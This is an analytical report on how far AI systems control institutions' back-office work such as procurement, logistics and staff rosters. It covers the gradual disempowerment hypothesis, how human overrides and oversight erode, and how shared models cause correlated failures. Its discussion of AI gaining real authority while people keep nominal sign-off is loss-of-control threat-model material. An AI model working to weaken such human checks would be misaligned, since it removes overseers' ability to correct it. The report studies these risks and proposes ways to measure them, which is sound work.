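# Measuring How Far AI Systems Control Institutions' Back-Office Operations

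## Back-office work, AI and the meaning of control

The back office of an institution is the internal work that keeps it running, such as purchasing, logistics, scheduling, invoicing and payroll, rather than work with customers or the public. Companies and governments have used software for this work for decades. They increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that used to need a person's judgement, such as which supplier to prefer, how hard to bargain, which truck to book and who works on Sunday.

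It is hard to say how large a part AI now plays in institutions' operations. People who study gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as institutions come to need them less, want to know whether this has begun. People who keep hospitals or ports running want to know what would stop if an AI system failed. Both groups are asking about AI's operational footprint, which is how much of an institution's operations it is involved in, measured by the functions, decisions or money affected. But most published figures record only whether an institution uses AI, which is a weak guide to who decides. Staff can still make every decision in a firm that uses AI in every department, while a firm that uses it at a single point may have nobody checking the result.

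### One purchase, from forecast to payment

A fictional hospital group buying examination gloves serves as an example here, and each stage of its purchase has a documented real counterpart. The purchase involves several generations of software, because institutions tend to add new systems on top of old ones. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) traces the sequence in purchasing. Expert systems came first and encoded buyers' knowledge as rules for assessing suppliers and planning stock. Electronic data interchange then let firms' computers exchange orders and invoices, and enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which keep a firm's stock, orders and accounts in one place, managed the transactions. In the 2010s, machine learning, which finds patterns in past records, brought demand forecasts and warnings about risky suppliers. The language models of the 2020s can read and write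 contracts, bids and emails. The newest systems are agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can carry out a series of tasks rather than only answer questions.

The glove purchase begins with a forecast of how many boxes the wards will need. A simple ERP rule reorders when stock falls below a set level, and textbook statistics can adjust that level for season and trend. This works for a modest catalogue. Ralf Herbrich, whose team built Amazon's forecasts, found that the textbook methods could handle perhaps 1,000 products, while Amazon had 20 million, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*. The team tested a series of formulas by using each to simulate the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what human staff had ordered. Once the predictions were good enough, Amazon showed them to its buyers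 as advice. Agents remove the need for a person to pass the forecast to the next step. In *Flowr* (2026), which describes a system for supermarket chains, one agent forecasts demand and passes the figure to another, which works out how much of each product to order.

Next the hospital group needs a supplier. Older software scored suppliers by fixed weights or used an optimisation solver, a program that searches for the cheapest plan within a set of constraints. Solvers still do a lot of this work. Microsoft uses one to equip its data centres, as Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues describe in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025). For each server request, the solver picks the hardware supplier, delivery date and floor location, and human planners confirm the plan. Machine learning made it possible to update a supplier's score as new records came in. The US General Services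 Administration updates its vendors' risk profiles this way, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement*, a survey of 37 government uses. Language models handle the paperwork. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues business agents, including one that puts suppliers' bids into a common format and highlights the trade-offs. According to the paper, this agent does more than 80% of the bid analysis.

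At Microsoft, the language model instead helps planners understand the solver's plans. Planners often could not see why the solver had produced a particular plan, and getting an explanation from the engineers could take days. Now a planner can ask in plain language, for example, what it would cost to take a delivery a week earlier. The model translates the question into a small change to the solver's equations, the solver runs again, and the model reports the difference. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the model is around 90% accurate and cuts the time planners spend investigating the plan by about 23%. This probably gives planners more influence than they had, since they can question a plan before they confirm it, although one answer in ten may mislead them.

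Software long played little part in negotiating prices. Buyers bargained with large suppliers but not with small ones. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that around 20% of Walmart's 100,000-plus suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it saved. Machine learning first changed this at Amazon. By about 2016, makers of handbags and phone accessories were entering offers for brief sales into a portal, and software determined whether Amazon would accept and how many units it would buy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018).

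Walmart gave its neglected negotiations to a chatbot from Pactum, which works within precise limits on what Walmart will concede. By the time the pilot had reached the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot had made deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish an assisted stage, in which AI drafts and people negotiate, from semi-autonomous and fully autonomous stages. They place the shipping company Maersk in the semi-autonomous stage because AI bargains over freight services and a human expert approves the final agreement. At Walmart, AI now settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. The quality of the deals depends partly on the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026)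 examined language models in a standard bargaining problem between supplier and buyer, and concluded that weaker models need an automatic check on profit, while stronger ones need only lighter monitoring.

Once the price is agreed, a person or a system has to place the order. ERP systems have long generated orders from fixed rules and sent them electronically, and machine learning mainly improved the quantities. An agent can also weigh a cheap supplier with a poor delivery record against a more expensive one, and write the order accordingly. In *Flowr*, the ordering agent shows its draft orders to a person for approval and, at the same time, passes them to another agent to send to suppliers. How much control the person has depends largely on whether approval comes before sending.

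Next, someone has to book a delivery slot for the gloves. A clerk and a haulier used to agree one by phone or email, perhaps using route-planning software and, later, machine-learned estimates of arrival times. The logistics company C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that it had hundreds of connected AI agents, which process an order in 90 seconds, and that it had automated appointments across 42,000 locations. Its orders agent also chooses between a full truckload and a shared truck, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. The company analysed two years of truckload shipments and found that those whose orders and appointments were handled by AI reached the market 11% faster on average. This is an association in the company's own data, and the announcement gives no figure for how often staff step in.

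Hospitals must also schedule their staff. Traditional scheduling software fills shifts one at a time by priority rules, and a manager fixes the result. A children's hospital at Sheba Medical Center in Israel worked this way in 2024, then switched for all of 2025 to a constraint solver that searches over the entire month's roster at once. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* (Gilad, 2026) compared 6,519 night shifts across the two years. The share of doctors' monthly schedules with more than six night calls fell from 16.6% to 3.9%, and the roster came out 21 days ahead instead of 11. Under both systems, the senior trainees who run the roster wrote the constraints and reviewed every draft. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, by Shia, Peng and colleagues, evaluated a Taiwanese hospital's system that adds a machine-learning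 forecast of how much work each person can bear. Neither scheduler is based on a language model, and it is unclear whether a survey respondent would call the Israeli one AI. An AI agent could take over communication about the roster, such as emails about swaps and sick leave.

When an invoice arrives, ERP software compares it with the order and the delivery record, and holds it if they disagree. Palkeet, the Finnish government's finance and personnel service centre, has bots that combine scripted steps of this kind with machine learning. Open Contracting Partnership describes one that checks invoices for format and missing data. Language models can extend the check to the contract. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that a carmaker fed thousands of supplier contracts to a language model and discovered volume discounts, worth millions of dollars, that its buyers had not been claiming. Payment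 has changed least. The ERP system still pays cleared invoices on the due date, and machine learning at most flags an odd payment. Agents so far do tasks peripheral to payment. For example, one in the *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* catalogue traces faults in the data that pass from personnel records to payroll, and proposes a fix for a person to approve.

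Public procurement platforms offer more AI features for planning a purchase than for any later stage. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2023 mapping of these platforms in which 54% of AI-based functions served planning before the tender, 31% served the tender, and 4% served the supply phase that follows. These percentages reflect which features are available rather than how much they are used, so one widely used invoice check could affect more money than a dozen unused planning tools.

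### Use, delegation, dependence and control

In this report, *use* means that AI takes some part in a task, however small. *Delegation* means that AI carries out a task or makes a choice without a person deciding each case. *Dependence* means that the institution could not do the work acceptably in the time available if the AI were withdrawn. *Control* means that AI output determines what happens, and in practice people do not or cannot change it.

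If a language model summarises five glove bids and the buyer still reads all five before choosing, the hospital group is only using AI. If the group lets software place the weekly glove order without a person deciding each case, it has delegated the task, but a clerk could still count the boxes and phone the supplier if the software failed. The group would become dependent if it could no longer manage without the system, for example because the system forecasts demand for 20,000 products and the planners who knew how to do it by hand have left. Even then, the group might still overrule the system. The head of supplies could check the forecast each morning and double the glove order before the flu season, and the supplier would deliver the doubled order.

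These are matters of degree. Shia and colleagues found that the time spent on scheduling in the Taiwanese hospital fell from 32 hours a month to six. The managers could presumably have gone back to the manual method after half a year. After five years, they could do so only if staff still had the extra 26 hours a month and remembered how. Delegation also varies by degree. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, reports that researchers increasingly treat decision authority as a continuum, with people and AI systems sharing authority in different proportions.

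Control can exist without delegation, so the four are not successive levels with control at the top. Suppose 40 suppliers can provide the gloves and an AI ranks them. The buyer opens only the first three files, compares them carefully and signs for the best. The audit file will show that a person chose the supplier, but the AI determined which three the buyer considered. No person decided to exclude the other 37, and if the AI had ranked a different three at the top, one of those would have won the contract.

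The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The buyer seems to give up no power, since they can scroll down at any time, but that doesn't help the supplier in fourth place. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a signature is a useful check only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

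An AI that places orders can control much less than the one that ranks. Suppose it may buy gloves only from the contracted supplier at the contracted price, it must order between 900 and 1,100 boxes a week, and the storeroom can cancel an order until six in the evening. The AI orders without asking anyone, but people chose the supplier and the price, and it can only choose a quantity within a 200-box range. Whoever wrote those limits controls the purchase, much as the trainees in Gilad's hospital kept some control of the roster through the constraints they gave the solver. The same software would control the purchase if the limits were widened to allow any supplier and any quantity, or if nobody checked its orders before the cancellation deadline.

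Control can also shift while the software stays much the same. When Amazon moved forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms under an initiative called "hands off the wheel", managers could at first override them easily, for instance to order more of a product before an advertising campaign. Later, managers could still override the algorithms but had to justify doing so, and people familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the push to automate made managers reluctant to try.

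The company's warehouses are a contrasting case. Software there recommends where to move workers as volumes change, but managers ignored it and even asked their superiors to switch off the staffing controls, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. A survey would correctly count these warehouses as users of AI, even though the AI controlled rather little in them. The AI may gain more control, however. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), relaying a Business Insider article based on internal documents, reports that Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change behaviour and made hard enforcement its goal for 2026.

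Both Amazon cases are informative because they show what happened when people disagreed with the software, which institutions seldom publish. Gilad had two years of finished rosters but no logs of the changes that the trainees made to the drafts, so it is unclear from the rosters alone whether the solver or the reviewers decided who worked on which night. Even the override rate, the share of AI recommendations or actions that a person changes or rejects, must be interpreted carefully, because a buyer who checks a good ranking and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never looks. This lack of evidence also weakens general claims. Open Contracting Partnership concludes that in public purchasing "AI supports decision-making, but does not replace it". That fits the purpose of the tools in most of its 37 cases, but the entries describe the tools' functions and don't measure how often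 an official departs from a score or an alert.

### Why this work draws little notice

A customer who gets a foolish answer from a chatbot can post a picture of it. The glove purchase has no such user, since a supplier ranked fourth will probably never learn that an AI did the ranking, and patients see only that gloves are available.

An institution may also start using AI without anyone deciding to adopt it. Much of this is embedded AI, meaning AI features inside software bought for another purpose. An update to the accounting system, for example, can switch on a new way of matching invoices. AI outside the institution may also do some of its work. If the hospital group's haulier books through C.H. Robinson, AI may arrange the delivery of the gloves even though the group owns no AI itself. C.H. Robinson's tools for automating email run in turn on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. None of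 this has to appear in the group's own records.

AI errors in back-office work also look like ordinary business problems. When Amazon's forecasts went wrong for white socks, Herbrich ordered a review of the data and found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings, as TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* recounts. Anyone outside the forecasting team would have seen only too many socks or too few, which happens in every shop. Back offices also make plenty of mistakes without AI, and the carmaker's unclaimed discounts show how long an expensive one can go unnoticed. Nobody therefore has reason to suspect a model when costs rise modestly or a supplier stops winning orders for no clear reason.

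### What the data sources count

Researchers therefore have to combine six kinds of source, each with its own unit. In surveys the unit is usually the firm, and sometimes the worker. Government registers list systems. Procurement and spending records consist of contracts and payments. Software vendors disclose numbers of customers or of products that include AI. AI providers' usage data consist of chatbot conversations and calls through the API, the interface through which an organisation's software calls a model directly. Only organisations' own records have the decision as their unit. These units cannot be converted into one another. The glove purchase might appear as one firm in a survey, three systems in a register, a contract with no mention of AI, one of a vendor's thousands of customers, 50,000 API calls with no indication of their purpose, and 400 orders, six of which somebody changed.

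## How routine delegation could reduce human influence

A hospital group that lets software order its gloves gives up very little control. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that humans could lose influence if most institutions handed over thousands of such tasks, each for a sensible reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the hypothesis and gives its fullest statement. Unlike the more familiar scenario of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system suddenly takes control, this one doesn't require any AI to seek power or any person to intend the result.

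### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently produce broadly what people want, without claiming that these systems are just. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot work without people. Firms need employees, who can leave, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population therefore has some reason to keep it fed and reasonably content. The influence people have because they are needed is easy to overlook, since every society so far has had it.

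If AI did the work more cheaply or better, people would no longer be needed for it. They would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, gives the example of a state that is funded by taxes on AI profits rather than by its citizens, and so has little incentive to represent them. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resource revenue, are a partial precedent. Politicians might still make the laws in name, but they would increasingly rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards.

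Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. For instance, a purchasing office whose managers look only at unit price has a motive to squeeze small suppliers. Its buyers may not have time to do this, but a negotiating chatbot does.

People who noticed these effects and held back from delegating would be at a competitive disadvantage. According to the lay summary of *Position*, those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A distributor that keeps ten buyers has to cover their salaries in its prices, and a rival with one buyer can undercut it. Much of the argument depends on this competitive pressure, since without it an institution that disliked the results could stop delegating.

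Finally, losing influence in one system weakens people's position in the others. Citizens might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies bring them further profit. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Permanence separates disempowerment from ordinary delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic means of restoring it.

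*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) makes a related argument mathematically, measuring a system's control by multiplying four quantities: the number of decisions it makes in a given time, the average impact of each, the number of places where each takes effect, and the share that take effect with no real chance for anyone outside the system to reverse them. Suppose two hospital groups each use the same software to place 400 glove orders a year. If staff have a real chance to cancel nine orders in ten at one group and only one in ten at the other, the software has nine times as much control at the second group.

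In the same model, each task goes to whichever person or system performs best for its cost. Each task a system is given also makes it fit the institution's other processes better, so it is given more tasks. AI could therefore accumulate work inside a single organisation even if that organisation has no outside competitors. This conclusion depends on fit growing with use, which is plausible for purchasing software but which the proof assumes rather than establishes.

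### What staff contribute besides their work

An instruction from the top of an institution does nothing until someone carries it out. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay on the US government's cost-cutting office, makes this point about presidential executive orders, which often have no real effect until they change what public servants do.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why public servants sometimes refuse unlawful orders. The law protects them if they refuse, a later government may prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political convictions. They also leak information. By default, AI agents would have none of these motives, and their developers would design them to obey and to keep government secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that became public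 because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Most of their cases involve soldiers or intelligence staff. Lawfare describes one that is closer to back-office work because it involved, in administrative terms, a stopped payment. A career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine.

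The number of people involved matters as well as their character. Suppose a fraudulent contract has to pass five employees, and each has a one-in-ten chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If software replaces four of them, the chance falls to 10%, unless the software raises an alarm. It may well do so, since a program can continually compare every supplier's bank details with the payroll. But management decides whether to install that check and who receives the alert.

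Staff also make exceptions, such as paying a small supplier early to keep it from going bankrupt. Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, defends officials' use of discretion when they give reasons for it, partly because algorithms work from statistical regularities and can mishandle unusual cases. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) goes further and argues that bureaucracies cannot fulfil their purposes without officials who are moral agents.

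The role of officials' discretion in government comes directly from Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state. Extending it to a company's buyers and schedulers is an inference, and the argument is weaker there because a private employee who refuses an instruction usually has less legal protection and often less reason to think the public would care.

When people do the work themselves, they keep the knowledge an institution would need to take it back from software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that discontinued its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the equipment a company owns and how its value declines. Employees had lost skills while using the software, but this became apparent only after the firm withdrew it. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not complete the task without it, which caused major problems for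 clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces the loss to complacency. As reliance grew, workers became less aware of the activity itself, did less to maintain their competence and assessed the output less carefully. The paper warns that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge such a loss. The software dates from before the era of language models, so the effect does not depend on recent AI.

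Experiments with AI assistants find something similar in individuals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On the fraction test, they solved 57% of the problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Running a supply office is very different from solving fractions, and its current staff may have years of experience to fall back on, but the next generation may not. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that juniors learn on the routine tasks that institutions are most likely to give to AI first, and that people who no longer do the work may become unable to judge it. *AI Debris* (2026) notes that an institution may still be short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human decisions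 after it removes an AI system.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) links these effects in a sequence. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a burden, so they delegate more, people's abilities decline, and eventually nobody can contest the decisions. The paper models a future government using assumed numbers, so it shows how the steps could connect but not how often they do.

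People can also lose control while keeping their jobs and their formal authority to approve decisions. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems that sort documents and draft decisions with the intermediaries of imperial China. After the An Lushan Rebellion, Tang emperors relied on palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow bureaucracy. The eunuchs gradually began deciding which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent, though he kept his formal powers. The analogy is imperfect because the eunuchs had ambitions, whereas a purchasing system ranks suppliers by criteria that somebody chose. Niu still names symptoms that an institution could look for in its own records: evidence that auditors can no longer trace, fewer options when a decision is made, and weaker ways to challenge the result.

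### Objections and replies

One objection is that owners and voters would still set the goals even if AI did the paperwork. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* develops this objection most fully. It argues that most people could lose influence but probably not everyone, and that a few people becoming very powerful is more likely. People would still own the capital, so they would receive the income from AI's work. Executives and heads of government would keep their positions and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay offers a guess that, if developers can reliably make AI do what they intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

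A defender of the hypothesis can reply that owners do not necessarily understand what they own, and that many shareholders already know little about what their companies do. Competition also limits what owners can change. A chief executive who dislikes something the company does to keep up with its rivals can stop it at that company but not at the others. The essay's author expects governments to regulate such cases and the few leading states and AI companies to be able to coordinate.

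The objection looks strong for the back office today, since a hospital group's board can still change its budget and purchasing policy. But it offers little reassurance about losing staff who act as a check on the board. If the software obeys the board perfectly, four of the five people who might have objected to a fraudulent contract are gone, and the board has more power than before.

Another objection is that clerks have lost tasks to machines for generations without losing the vote, and that rules in ERP systems have reordered stock for decades. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while people moved to others that employers still needed them for. AI may be able to do those new tasks too, including making the decisions. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that automating the back office would not disempower anyone as long as institutions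 still needed people for other things. The argument depends on AI replacing people across most kinds of work, and counting purchasing systems cannot establish that.

Discretion can also do harm. A clerk who can delay a suspicious payment can delay an honest one to get a bribe from the supplier. In the example of the five employees, the chance of an objection is still 41% for a good contract with a supplier they dislike. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that few people would call the human bureaucracy a model of efficiency, and they disagree among themselves about how large a role AI should have. In Gilad's hospital, the constraint solver shared out night duty more evenly than the older scheduling software and its manual corrections had. Reducing discretion probably helps where exceptions mostly benefit insiders and hurts where they correct bad rules, so researchers would have to examine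 the exceptions themselves.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more capable and has good goals. Data on who makes decisions cannot settle this dispute over whether human influence is worth keeping.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the forecast itself, because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People do organise against technology that harms them, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because their laws and labour protections differ. The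 Amazon warehouse case is evidence for both sides, since managers resisted the staffing software and the company then set out to enforce it.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that if the process is slow, people may also have time to understand it and respond. The accounting case partly supports this, since Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also describe how the firm and its employees recovered. But the firm discovered the problem only after it had withdrawn the software. Public reports of AI failures may not give an earlier warning. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this to mean that such administrations absorb failures internally. The same correlation would appear if they made fewer mistakes, so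 a low count of incidents is not evidence for either explanation.

### What the argument predicts

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for each part of society. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, distinct from the shares of labour and capital. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's part in making and applying law. Such measures could reveal a large change in society, but not whether storeroom staff can still cancel an order. Shu and Wei come closer to this level of detail, since they expect machines to initiate a growing share of decisions and people to intervene less often. Kulveit and colleagues do not make more specific predictions about offices, but their premises imply some.

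If competition drives delegation, institutions under more pressure should delegate sooner and more. Comparing hospital groups that do similar work would test this better than comparing supermarkets with national archives, because supermarkets also place far more repetitive orders. Hospital groups that face a new rival or a sudden budget cut should delegate more purchasing to AI than the rest, and those that hold back despite the pressure should lose patients, contracts or funding. If groups that keep human buyers do just as well for years, then competition doesn't drive delegation in this kind of work.

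Override rates should fall, either because the AI makes fewer errors or because staff catch fewer of them. Suppose that 10% of an AI's orders are wrong, and that staff catch 80% of the errors and leave correct orders alone, so they override 8% of orders. If a better model reduces the errors to 2%, the override rate falls to 1.6% and people have lost no influence. The rate also falls to 1.6% if the model stays the same but staff catch only 16% of its errors. If routine delegation reduces human influence in this second way, overrides should fall faster than errors do. It would be evidence against this if staff kept catching the same share of errors for several years.

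Staff are also likely to lose the skill to do the work manually, probably without anyone paying much notice. A questionnaire to managers could easily miss this, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found skill loss that nobody acknowledged. An institution could instead ask staff to do a week's ordering without the software, and record how long it takes and what goes wrong. If they manage well, or can relearn the work within days, the institution has lost little by delegating.

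The accounting firm reversed its delegation, though painfully, which contradicts the boldest prediction, that institutions never do so. A more defensible prediction is that reversal becomes rarer and more expensive the longer software has done the work. To test this, researchers would need to know what happened after each system was withdrawn, especially whether people resumed the work or another system took it over. If people resume it as readily after ten years as after one, the claim that delegation becomes irreversible has little support.

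None of these tests distinguishes general disempowerment from the concentration of power in a few people, because staff lose influence in both. Researchers could tell the two apart by observing what happens when leaders change their instructions. Suppose a board tells its purchasing office to favour local suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues expect obedient AI agents to make leaders' orders more effective, so if power is concentrating, purchases should change faster than they did when staff could delay carrying out orders. If leaders are losing influence too, purchases should respond less and less to such instructions, either because nobody can make the system follow the new goal or because competition makes following it too costly.

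All of these changes would take years to observe, and a defender of the argument could always reply that the decline has not started yet. Researchers can rule out that reply only by deciding in advance how large a change they expect and by when.

### An early indicator or a harmless change

If cheap AI and competition together lead institutions to delegate work and lose skill, this should happen early in back-office work such as purchasing and scheduling, where the tasks are repetitive, the savings are easy to count and customers rarely object. Finding it there would not show that people had lost influence over institutions, because a hospital group could hand over all its ordering while voters and owners kept every power they have now.

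Much of this delegation is probably harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, argues that deferring to AI is not a problem in itself and does not necessarily indicate disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats delegation as harmless when the system is reliable and the skill it displaces matters only in limited contexts. Deciding how many boxes of gloves to order meets both conditions fairly well. Choosing suppliers meets them less well, since a firm may depend on the contract and people may need to defend the choice. Stopping a payment for political reasons is different, however reliable the software is, because the skill at stake is an employee's ability to recognise that an instruction is improper.

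A rise in the number of delegated orders is therefore weak evidence of disempowerment. It would be more worrying if new instructions from the same institutions' leaders had less and less effect on what the software did, and if the institutions could no longer take the work back. That inability would be a problem even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the institution would have nobody to do the work when the software failed.

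## How dependence on AI affects resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep essential work going through a disruption and recover afterwards. It is separate from disempowerment, because a hospital group may be free to overrule its purchasing software every day and still be unable to buy gloves without it. The argument that AI threatens resilience requires only that many institutions rely on a few systems and have lost the means to work without them. It doesn't require anyone to lose sight of human goals, or the damage to be permanent. It is also easier to test than the argument about disempowerment, because systems do fail and the consequences usually appear within days.

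Dependence on AI can make back-office work less resilient in three ways. A technical fault, cyberattack, bankruptcy or government order may make a provider unavailable, cutting off all its customers at once. The system may also keep running but make the same mistake for many users, such as underestimating the demand for gloves at 50 hospital groups in the same winter. No error message appears, so unless someone reviews the forecasts properly, the groups discover the mistake when they all call the same wholesalers for more gloves. Finally, staff may lose the skill to do the work by hand, as they did at the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. This loss does not interrupt the work by itself, but it can leave staff unable to handle an interruption that they could once have worked through.

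### The arithmetic of shared suppliers

Suppose 100 hospital groups each face a 1% chance in any year that their purchasing software fails. If each group has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the expected number of failures a year is 100 × 0.01, or 1. If all the groups share one supplier, the expected number is still 1, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 groups' software fails together.

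The number of failures per year varies more when the groups share one supplier. The standard deviation is then 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, compared with √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1, when suppliers are independent. With independent suppliers, most years have at most two failures, and the chance of ten or more in a year is below one in a million. With a shared supplier, 99 years in 100 pass without trouble, and in the other year no group can order. A good record is weak evidence of safety when everyone shares a supplier, because the 100 groups would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a failure.

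Most markets lie between these extremes. The Herfindahl index, *H*, measures a market's concentration as the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 1/*n* if *n* suppliers have equal shares. If suppliers fail independently, each with probability *p*, and each failure stops all of that supplier's customers, the number of institutions stopped, out of *N*, has a standard deviation of *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*H*). Failures therefore cluster more in a more concentrated market.

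| How 100 institutions share suppliers | Herfindahl index | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier each | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Ten suppliers with 10 institutions each | 0.10 | 1 | 3.1 |
| One supplier with 70, three with 10 each | 0.52 | 1 | 7.2 |
| One supplier for all | 1.00 | 1 | 9.9 |

A concentration index, the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, depends on which suppliers a researcher counts. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Suppose that ten software vendors each serve ten different hospital groups, so the index for vendors is 0.10. If seven of those vendors use the same language model and the other three each use a different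 one, the index for models is 0.52. A failure of the shared model would stop the vendors' software at 70 groups, many of which may not know that they depend on the same model, because their contracts are with the vendors.

Some of the best public figures on concentration come from surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Stability Board reports that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of providers in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These shares put the index at no more than about 0.06 in 2022 and between 0.064 and 0.19 in 2024, so concentration almost certainly rose. The top three cloud providers had about three quarters of usage, which puts the index for cloud computing at 0.19 or more. But the model figures count how often firms named a provider, regardless of how much work they gave it. The firms also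 rated only about 16% of third-party AI uses as highly material, so a concentrated market did not yet mean that much essential work depended on it.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's error

The formula assumes that suppliers fail independently. That may be roughly true of outages, at least for providers with separate data centres, but it is doubtful for errors. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), summarising the founding work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, explains that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would, because its failures affect all its users at once.

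Different AI models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Hospital groups that each choose the best model available may therefore make similar mistakes, even if they buy from different suppliers.

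These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher assumes about how independent answers would look, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Exam questions are also very different from back-office tasks such as ordering gloves.

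Copies of a single model are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the theoretical case, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. The correlation isn't perfect because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, but it is high enough to remove most of the benefit of asking several times. *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are together worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4. In the second paper's simulated prediction market, ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, and one agent alone was right 70.2%.

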